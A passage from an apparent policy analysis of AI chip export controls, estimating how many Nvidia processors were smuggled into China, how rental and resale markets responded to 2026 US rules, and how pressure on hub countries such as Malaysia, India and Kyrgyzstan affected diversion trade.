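| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Apex's agreement is for 44,820 petaflops, which is about 717 million TPP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 60 times the threshold.

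A Chinese firm can still rent enough computing below the threshold at one site for serious work, although much less than leading developers use. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 759 processors, that would take about five months.

A customer could also try to split its rental. BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, so a customer renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies would apparently stay outside the rule. Splitting makes large training runs harder, because they need fast connections between processors. It is less of a problem for running finished models, because each site can answer requests on its own.

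Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. This lets BIS threaten to restrict an operator's future shipments even where it has no practical way to switch off installed servers. It is too early to tell whether providers will drop their Chinese customers, seek licences or restructure their contracts.

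### Buyers on no list

An unlisted buyer seeking to use processors in Southeast Asia could be a start-up, a criminal group or a company hiding its purpose. Before November 2026, US rules did very little to stop such a buyer if it had no Chinese parent company.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy H100 servers for use in Malaysia or Singapore | No licence | Licence, unless the buyer has a US parent |
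| Buy them second-hand within Malaysia | No licence | Licence, unless the buyer has a US parent |
| Buy them for use in the UAE or Vietnam | Licence | Licence |
| Buy them for use in Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Rent any number, with no Chinese parent | No licence | No licence |
| Rent up to 759 H100s, with a Chinese parent | No licence | No licence |
| Rent more at one site, with a Chinese parent | Generally no licence | Supplier needs a licence for the hardware |

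These entries cover cases where the seller does not know of a forbidden purpose, such as onward shipment to China. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 covers exports, transshipments and transits, so it does not affect a buyer who keeps the servers in Malaysia.

Under the licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore, an official must now consider a chip purchase before it happens. Previously, the seller alone decided whether the buyer was plausible. Renting computing power still requires no such review for a buyer without a Chinese parent company, and is now the easier route in both countries.

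Sellers mostly check buyers' names against government lists. Nvidia says its policy is to strictly follow the Commerce and Treasury lists and the bans on certain end users. A buyer who is on none of the lists automatically passes the first of these checks. For large orders, suppliers also ask for an end-user declaration and sometimes for proof of a building with enough power. Even a shell company such as Hao Global could place very large orders in the US. A buyer who has a data centre and intends to use it would satisfy these checks more easily than a smuggler.

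Cost may be a bigger obstacle than the checks. One H100 server costs about $244,000 at Speedmatrix's prices, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the remote-access threshold would cost about $23 million before networking, space and electricity. A well-funded company or a large criminal operation could afford that, but it would leave bank records and need a lease and a power contract. The bank, landlord or electricity supplier might ask who the customer is.

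Renting leaves fewer traces. Small customers of a self-service cloud can usually start with an account and a payment card, while renting thousands of processors requires a negotiated contract and often a deposit. US cloud firms have to refuse anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, but again they check only the name the customer gives.

That name may belong to an intermediary. Datasection contracts through a partner to protect clients' data, and for Tencent the partner is NowNaw, a Tokyo company. Tencent says its use of cloud services is transparent and legal, and Datasection's chief executive says the company obtained approvals from the Commerce Department and Nvidia. The arrangement shows that a reputable customer can have an ordinary reason to use an intermediary, so a provider cannot treat every intermediary as a sign of fraud.

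The new rule gives providers a reason to ask where a customer's ultimate parent is based. This is easy to establish for a public company but can be very hard for a private one with owners in several countries, as C4ADS found with Megaspeed. A cloud firm's sales staff also have less time and fewer records than specialist investigators.

A buyer who passes these checks can still lose access later, because companies that do business with the US can cut off the hardware. A server already in Shenzhen does not carry this risk, since it does not depend on a Malaysian landlord. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026, months before any US listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. After the listings, Malaysia told operators to avoid the seven companies involved, as Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent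 about Megaspeed* (2026) reports. By 3 December, ten days after the US listed Megaspeed, another operator, DayOne, had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

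## Estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled to China

Prosecutors and reporters have counted the servers in a few large cases, but a total for the whole trade must also include undetected schemes. The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

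The unit expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 processors needed to supply it, based on their performance in 8-bit arithmetic. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.3, and a B200 counts as about 2.5. The total covers only hardware inside China, not processors that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Epoch AI's researchers made two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left lawful trade outside China, and the resale estimate starts with chips on sale inside it. A smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers chose and calculates a total. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. This range reflects the researchers'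 uncertainty about the inputs, so it may not include the true total if they chose the input ranges badly.

### Starting from alleged diversions

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with twelve allegations from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that clearly failed. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro servers (141,000 H100e) and the processors that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's data centres (111,000 H100e) make up 89% of that total. How many chips from either case reached China is still unproven.

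The researchers therefore reduce these numbers. They assume that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed. They also apply a general discount for false or overstated reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, they divide the result by the share of smuggling that they think investigators and journalists have detected.

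A simplified version, which takes the middle of each range instead of drawing random values, can be worked out by hand.

| Allegation | Alleged H100e | Share that arrived | H100e that arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,250 |

An accuracy of 80% leaves 153,000 H100e. If that is a quarter of all smuggling (a 25% detection rate), the total is 612,000. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The next table repeats the hand calculation, changing only the detection rate.

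| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Changing this number alone produces almost the whole range of Epoch AI's published diversion estimate. Whether the missing Megaspeed chips reached China matters less. At 25% detection, the hand calculation gives 434,000 if none of them did and 790,000 if all of them did.

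### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives the 90% range for detection as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. The medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate of smuggled chips.

The researchers based the rate partly on studies of other crimes, which suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. They consider these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can trace the company's earlier sales. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors traced two years of purchases this way. But some investigations are still secret, and some smugglers have probably attracted no suspicion.

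The comparison with tax evasion is limited because the detection rate for chips rests on judgement alone. Tax agencies can audit people at random to measure how much their ordinary checks miss, but nobody has audited a random sample of AI servers in Southeast Asia.

It is also unclear how a new case should change the estimate. The EarthMade charges of October 2026 cover more than $300 million of servers from 2023 and 2024, or about 8,600 processors. An estimate made in April 2026 should already have included these servers among the undetected ones, so their discovery is a better reason to raise the detection rate than to raise the total. If the detection rate instead stayed at 25% and the processors were H100s, adding them to the hand calculation would raise the total by about 27,000 H100e.

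### Starting from sellers in China

Epoch AI calculated its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. It based the number of sellers on press reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI used a 90% range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts.

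Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. Many sellers told the Wall Street Journal that they had dozens of chips a month, while a New York Times source described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers, the whole market would be about 15,000 chips a year at the low end and 900,000 at the high end. The geometric mean of the range is about 1,600 chips per seller, which would make the total 120,000.

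Some companies import chips themselves, without using a reseller that a journalist could find. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through visible sellers, which raises the estimate from 120,000 to about 146,000. The simulation gives higher results because a few very large sellers raise the average.

One of these, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of servers over three months in mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. At the prices in that article, this would buy some 800 to 950 servers with eight B200s each, or about 7,000 chips. Epoch AI therefore allowed for sellers with annual sales of up to about 40,000 chips during that period.

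The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Counting sellers can lead to overestimates, because several dealers may advertise the same servers and some may have no stock. It can also miss dealers who have a few regular customers and don't need to advertise.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combined the results by averaging draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, which raise the median of the average. For example, if each simulation were equally likely to give 400,000, 600,000 or 1.1 million, each would have a median of 600,000, but the average of two independent draws would have a median of 750,000.

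Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because a high draw from one is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable only if their errors have different causes. The estimates share some evidence, since five of the twelve alleged diversions also appear among the resale cases. The true range of uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The share of China's computing

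Epoch AI estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through lawful imports and its own production. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.86 million, and smuggled chips make up 35% of it. That share would be 19% at the bottom of the 90% range and 57% at the top.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has 452,000 H100e from smuggled chips, 460,000 from lawful imports and 904,000 from Chinese makers. By those figures, smuggling supplied a quarter of the computing power inside China. ChinaTalk also simulated how much computing power Chinese firms could use remotely in other countries and got a median of 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. If the median is right, renting abroad gave Chinese firms more than twice as much computing power as smuggling, and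 smuggled chips made up 16% of the total they could use.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, after restricted processors were found in state-owned China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible relative to the world's AI computing, since 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of it. The same chips matter far more to China, which has much less computing.

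### Why three estimates are not three confirmations

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first widely used estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their simulation models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, order large quantities directly from server makers and re-export part of them.

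ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and simulated only 2025, getting 312,000 H100e for that year. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. All three estimates relied on many of the same press reports, including reports of two orders worth $103 million and $120 million, so their agreement mainly shows that the researchers interpreted this evidence similarly. If the press reports exaggerated the number of active sellers, all three estimates could be too high.

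One piece of evidence can change an estimate substantially. The Super Micro charges of March 2026 led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the servers in the indictment had left Super Micro long before the charges.

Epoch AI also compared the estimates by number of chips, where they agree more closely than in H100e.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's figure is higher by |
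| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 24% |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 30% |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 | 54% |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | 54% |

The difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers chose. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, while Epoch AI assumed more H100s and H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk did. Ten thousand A100s provide about 3,000 H100e of computing capacity and ten thousand B200s about 25,000, so estimates with the same number of chips can differ widely in capacity.

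ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100 equivalents counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100 equivalent, although CNAS's own mix of models implies only about 103,000. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The only CNAS evidence that doesn't come from journalists is a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 processors and card listings around 400, which implies about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Stock on one date also doesn't show how many chips had already been sold. Still, the listings make a total of only a few thousand smuggled chips hard to believe.

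### Why trade records show so little

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records from 2023 to 2025 were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. At the $34,000 per processor that Megaspeed paid, $13.4 million would buy about 400 processors. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, more than a thousand times as many.

Most of this gap probably exists because C4ADS could count only chips named in the records. Smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS, and a search for "H100" misses any shipment with a false or vague label. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes how Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers declared as computer components in June 2026. The servers were worth about as much as all 50 shipments together. Smugglers may also take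 servers apart. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and then brought into China. Nvidia called this far-fetched, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Other searches of this kind also found little. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. C4ADS also found contracts under which Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million) between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that such chips are often buried in large orders with many products and vendors. Private companies, which probably buy far more, don't have to publish their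 contracts.

The two countries' records of their total server trade can be compared without knowing which chips were traded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain this gap well, because an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the sale, while the importer in China may have none. Chinese law allows the purchase as long as the importer pays its taxes, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*.

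At $34,000 per processor, the $3.2 billion gap would cover about 94,000 processors, a fifth of Epoch AI's modelled number. That is plausible for a single route. However, import statistics often record where goods were made rather than where they were last shipped from. If a factory in Malaysia sold ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resold them to Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. Epoch AI therefore says only that the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

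### The market in 2025

*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, remains the best public evidence on the availability of restricted chips in China. It used sales contracts, company documents and interviews to trace more than $1 billion of these chips sold there over three months. Hundreds of traders and data centre suppliers were using social media groups to find customers, and sellers openly advertised H100s, H200s and B200s on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. One distributor told the newspaper, "There's no shortage." Some sellers were already taking orders for the B300, which Nvidia had not yet launched.

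Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Four quarters at that rate would total 176,000 H100e, well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025. The $1 billion is a minimum because it covers only sales that the reporters could trace. Even so, most of the modelled total consists of sales that nobody has documented.

Resale prices were typically 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, although individual deals varied more. A dealer called Mike sold servers worth about $180 million for $230 million, a markup of 28%, and another dealer, Leslie Zhou, roughly doubled the price. In mid-2025, a server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000), about 50% more than in the US. A large technology company can afford a premium of this size, though it would strain a start-up's budget. The premium also suggests that supply was keeping up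 with much of the demand.

Low rental prices support the same conclusion. In 2024, Nvidia's high-end chips were cheaper to access in China than in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

### Prices in 2026

Nvidia server prices in China rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* carries a Reuters report from April, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* summarises Financial Times figures from June.

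| B300 server (eight processors) | Price in China | US price | Premium in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000–590,000) | About $500,000 | About 15% |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | About 80% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 100–175% |

The June premium depends on whether the US price was about $400,000, as the Financial Times reported, or $550,000, as Reuters reported. The price in yuan doubled in either case.

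Buyers also turned to older and weaker hardware. The price of servers with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Rental rates in China, once lower than those in the US, now match or exceed them. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, about three years' rent would equal the purchase price.

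Traders blame the higher prices on the crackdown on smuggling that followed the Super Micro charges, but prices could have risen even if just as many chips arrived. Demand was also growing quickly. Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard. Memory chips became more expensive everywhere, but the US price of a B300 server rose by only about 10% between late 2025 and April, so something specific to China must explain most of the increase there. None of the three models covers 2026, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many chips were smuggled into China.

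Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that B300 servers were still on offer in Shenzhen in November despite high prices. One vendor there said that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. If so, China is itself a hub for AI hardware, but this is one vendor's claim and he gave no quantities.

### Repairs without a warranty

Nvidia provides no service or support for restricted systems in China and calls data centres built from smuggled chips a "dead-end", according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers therefore have to keep spares or find someone else to repair the hardware, an added cost that is not in the purchase price and that authorised customers do not face.

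Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild banned processors by hand. These repairs work for a single card, but it is harder to judge how well they work for thousands of connected processors, where one fault can interrupt a training run. According to ChinaTalk, it is still unclear how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix such problems. Estimates in H100e count every chip that arrived as if it worked, so they probably somewhat overstate the computing power Chinese firms get from smuggled hardware.

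### How lawful sales affect smuggling

A Chinese company has less reason to pay a smuggler if it can lawfully import a chip that meets its needs. The H20 had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its plentiful fast memory made it suitable for running trained models. Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s between early 2024 and April 2025, when sales stopped. They spent almost $18 billion on these chips, which had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

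H20 sales averaged roughly 45,000 H100e a quarter. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of chips, or about 44,000 H100e, were smuggled in the three months after those sales stopped. These similar totals do not show that smugglers replaced the H20, because they brought in only about 24,000 chips, compared with an average of around 300,000 H20s a quarter, and H100e does not count the memory that made the H20 useful. But the sudden loss of a legal product did give buyers a reason to look elsewhere.

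Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the US decided in July 2025 to allow H20 sales to China again, but China then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether smuggling recovered when lawful sales did not resume.

The H200 could have done more to reduce smuggling because it is far more powerful. But after the US approved sales in December 2025, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips, and months later the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies. The Standard reports that uncertainty about the H200 helped push up the price of B300s. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Nvidia did not begin shipping H200s to China until September 2026, and then only in small numbers and under tight conditions. According to China Money Network, US conditions were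 still complicating shipments in November, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy. Lawful H200s have therefore probably done little so far to replace smuggled chips.

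## What happened when hub countries came under pressure

A route that works today can close if the hub's government or banks decide that the trade harms them too much. Comparing trade before and after a foreign government applied pressure shows how often routes have closed. But a fall in a hub's recorded exports to Russia does not necessarily mean that the trade has ended. Traders may have moved it to another country, whose exports of the same goods should then rise within a few months. Or they may have stopped declaring it, in which case it no longer appears in customs data.

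### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled trade for Russia's arms industry. A bank in Istanbul or Almaty usually settles dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York. The order lets the US Treasury close or restrict that account, or freeze the foreign bank's US assets, if the foreign bank handled a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base. Transactions that supply Russia with certain goods also count, including types of machine tools, bearings, optical systems and navigation instruments.

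Under the order, the Treasury does not have to show that a bank knew what it was paying for. This is much harsher than US export rules, under which a seller's liability depends largely on knowledge. Banks therefore have reason to refuse any Russian payment they cannot fully explain. In June 2024 the Treasury raised the risk again by widening its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone sanctioned under its main Russia programme, even large commercial banks such as Sberbank.

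Banks in China, the UAE and Turkey reacted quickly. By March 2024, they had tightened their checks so much that even Russian oil exporters, who were not the target, faced long payment delays. In the same months, Turkey's exports to Russia dropped by more than a quarter, and US officials recorded falls in CHP shipments through Hong Kong and mainland China.

The Turkish decline has lasted, but it is a poor measure of how many weapon parts the order stopped, because banks that refuse every doubtful payment also block trade in civilian goods such as tomatoes. There are no product-level figures for the UAE, so even a rough measure is impossible there.

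According to Risinger and colleagues, the US also warned Central Asian states, which then changed their behaviour. But Kazakhstan's product-level figures stop two months after the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kazakh traders stopped selling these goods or the sales are just missing from the data. The gap may be an ordinary delay in reporting.

Some traders found other ways to pay. Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026), a law firm's summary of measures from April 2026, describes a new EU ban on dealing with firms whose netting and settlement services frustrate sanctions. Netting settles debts without sending money across the border. Suppose a Russian importer owes a Chinese factory 10 million yuan for electronics, while a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company the same amount. The refinery can pay the factory inside China, and the importer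 can pay the oil company inside Russia, so no bank sees a payment from Russia to China for the electronics.

The same EU package barred transactions with two banks in Kyrgyzstan, one in Laos and one in Azerbaijan. This suggests some business had moved to banks with less to lose. But the EU also lifted its bans on five banks in China and Tajikistan after finding that they had stopped the offending business and corrected the problems. Pressure on a named bank can therefore change at least that bank's conduct.

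### India and Malaysia in 2024

India had the sharpest fall in the KSE Institute's data. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3.A goods a month, a category that includes transistors, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more, then fell to $7 million in September.

Risinger and colleagues mainly credit the threat to banks. In July 2024 the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association about transactions that sent sensitive goods to Russia. The researchers think efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade played a smaller role. Russia was selling India large amounts of oil and had reason to spend some of the proceeds on Indian goods.

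The timing fits this explanation only roughly, because sales peaked the month after the warning. Exporters may have been shipping orders that buyers had already paid for, or hurrying to deliver before the banks acted. The surge may also have come from a few very large orders and might have ended without a warning. September's figure was within the normal range for 2023, so the trade returned to its old level rather than disappearing.

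The lost trade probably did not all move to another country that reports its exports. The fall was $130 million a month, about a third of Russia's estimated monthly CHP imports in early 2025, and a shift of that size should be easy to see. Thailand's exports of all CHP items to Russia peaked at $32 million in February 2025, which would cover at most a quarter of the fall. Most of the trade probably ended, although the UAE could have taken over some of it unseen, and Indian exporters could have declared the goods under codes not on the CHP list.

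Malaysia's exports of Tier 3.B goods to Russia, such as bearings and optical sights, peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The tracker doesn't give a cause. India's surge peaked in the same month, and the US order threatens banks over goods that include bearings and optical systems, so the same threat may have ended both surges.

But Thailand was also becoming a large supplier of Tier 3.B goods, and its record month came half a year after Malaysia's. The timing and amounts are consistent with buyers having moved from Malaysia to Thailand. Thailand then stopped reporting. Risinger and colleagues think that Russia's total imports of these goods have probably declined little, so the pressure seems to have closed the Malaysian route without reducing Russia's supply much.

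Both cases show the risk to a Russian buyer of relying on one hub. India went from a minor supplier to the second largest and back in less than a year. A factory that had planned its production around Indian deliveries would have had a few weeks to find another source.

### The EU's measure against Kyrgyzstan

The EU can block its own exports to a hub country under a legal basis it adopted in June 2023. The EU must already ban the export of those goods to Russia, and there must be a high and continuing risk that they will reach Russia from the hub country. That country must also have failed systematically and persistently to prevent this, despite earlier outreach and help from the EU.

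The EU first used this power on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. Exporters now need a licence or an exemption to send the country machining centres (computer-controlled metal-cutting machines) or network equipment such as routers. The restriction also covers related services. Both types of goods are on the CHP list, but the measure does not cover the other 48 codes on the list, including all integrated circuits.

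The Kyrgyz foreign ministry replied that it had supplied every document the EU asked for. This only partly answers the accusation, because the legal test concerns the failure to stop goods, and a government can cooperate fully with foreign officials and still fail to stop them at an open border.

The measure's main strength is that EU customs officers can enforce it without relying on Kyrgyz officers. Officers in Latvia or Poland can now stop a machining centre before it leaves the EU, even if the driver meant to unload it in Russia on the way. This was harder when the declared destination was lawful.

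There is no good public evidence yet of the effect on Russia. EU exports of the two types of goods to Kyrgyzstan will almost certainly fall, but that alone would be weak evidence about Russian imports. A useful comparison would also cover EU exports to Kazakhstan and Armenia, which belong to the same customs union and are not subject to the measure, and to Uzbekistan and Georgia. If those exports rose by about as much as exports to Kyrgyzstan fell, traders would probably have just changed the destination on the papers.

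The UK chose a more flexible design. According to Covington, rules that took effect on 13 May 2026 let the government tell an exporter that a particular sale risks diversion to a sanctioned destination. It is then a crime to go ahead without a licence. The rules work for any country, so officials can still use them when the trade moves to another hub. But officials must first learn of the risk, and an exporter who has received no notice can ship as usual.

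### Malaysia's permit rule and the seizures of 2026

Malaysia has gone further against chip smuggling than most hubs have. Customs officers made two large seizures under its July 2025 permit rule, both at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. The two are easy to confuse in news reports because their values are so close.

| | June seizure | October seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date found | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
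| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |

The June details come from Reuters' *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and the October details come from AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. These were separate shipments, since the dates, declarations and number of servers differ. Each October server was worth more than twice as much as each June server, probably because the October servers held newer processors.

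Both shipments came from elsewhere in Asia and were in the airport's free trade zone, on their way to another Asian country. Goods in such a zone have not formally entered Malaysia. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that this lets honest traders reroute cargo without paying local duties, but also lets smugglers hide where a shipment started. Officials did not name the destination or the maker of the chips, so it is likely but not certain that these were Nvidia servers bound for China.

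Customs officials suspect that one network was behind both shipments. They link it to at least five cases, with seizures totaling more than RM100 million, or about $25 million according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The June and October seizures alone add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were small unless the official total is well above RM100 million.

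If the suspicion is right, the network lost $13 million of hardware in June and tried again with a similar amount four months later. High prices in China could explain why it tried again. When a server sells for twice what it cost, as B300 servers did in June 2026, a smuggler can lose half of all shipments and still break even, before paying for transport and bribes. One or two seizures a year would not make such a business unprofitable.

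Before the permit rule took effect in July 2025, officers who opened these crates would have found only a false declaration. Under the rule, the missing permit was also a violation. In the US and Singapore court cases whose origins are known, investigators depended on tips. Malaysian customs found these servers by inspection, though a tip may have told them where to look. The $25 million seized is small compared with the suspected trade, at under 2% of one year's share of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade.

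Malaysia controls exports much more closely than imports. It requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose their users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that he asked how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

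The complaint about US secrecy is fair, but the ministry also lacks the names it wants partly because of Malaysia's own choices. Malaysia's customs records were detailed enough for journalists to count much of Megaspeed's hardware. Requiring an import permit would give the ministry those names, but it would also create more paperwork for an industry it is trying to attract.

The Malaysian government's position changed quickly after the Megaspeed scandal broke. On 10 November, Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation. On 18 November, he told data centres to follow the new US rules, but said Malaysia had received no evidence that their tenants had illegally re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A day later, his deputy announced a review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip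 shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

### The licence requirement for five countries

Under the US rule of 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cited the risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

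Qualifying buyers with a headquarters or parent company in the United States don't need a licence, though the supplier has to report the sale. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. If licences are slow, American cloud companies will probably own more of the region's computing.

The exemption is based on the assumption that US companies are safer, but a US address does not guarantee this. Hao Global, a shell company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling. A smuggler might also try to qualify by setting up an American parent company for a Malaysian subsidiary. The reports would at least give BIS a name and a record of each sale, which it often lacked before.

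It is much too early to see the rule's effect on chip shipments, but investors reacted before it existed. Bankers told Teoh that by 13 November lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose group supplies space to Megaspeed, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. One investment banker said that no lender would lend to a company once the US had opened an investigation into it.

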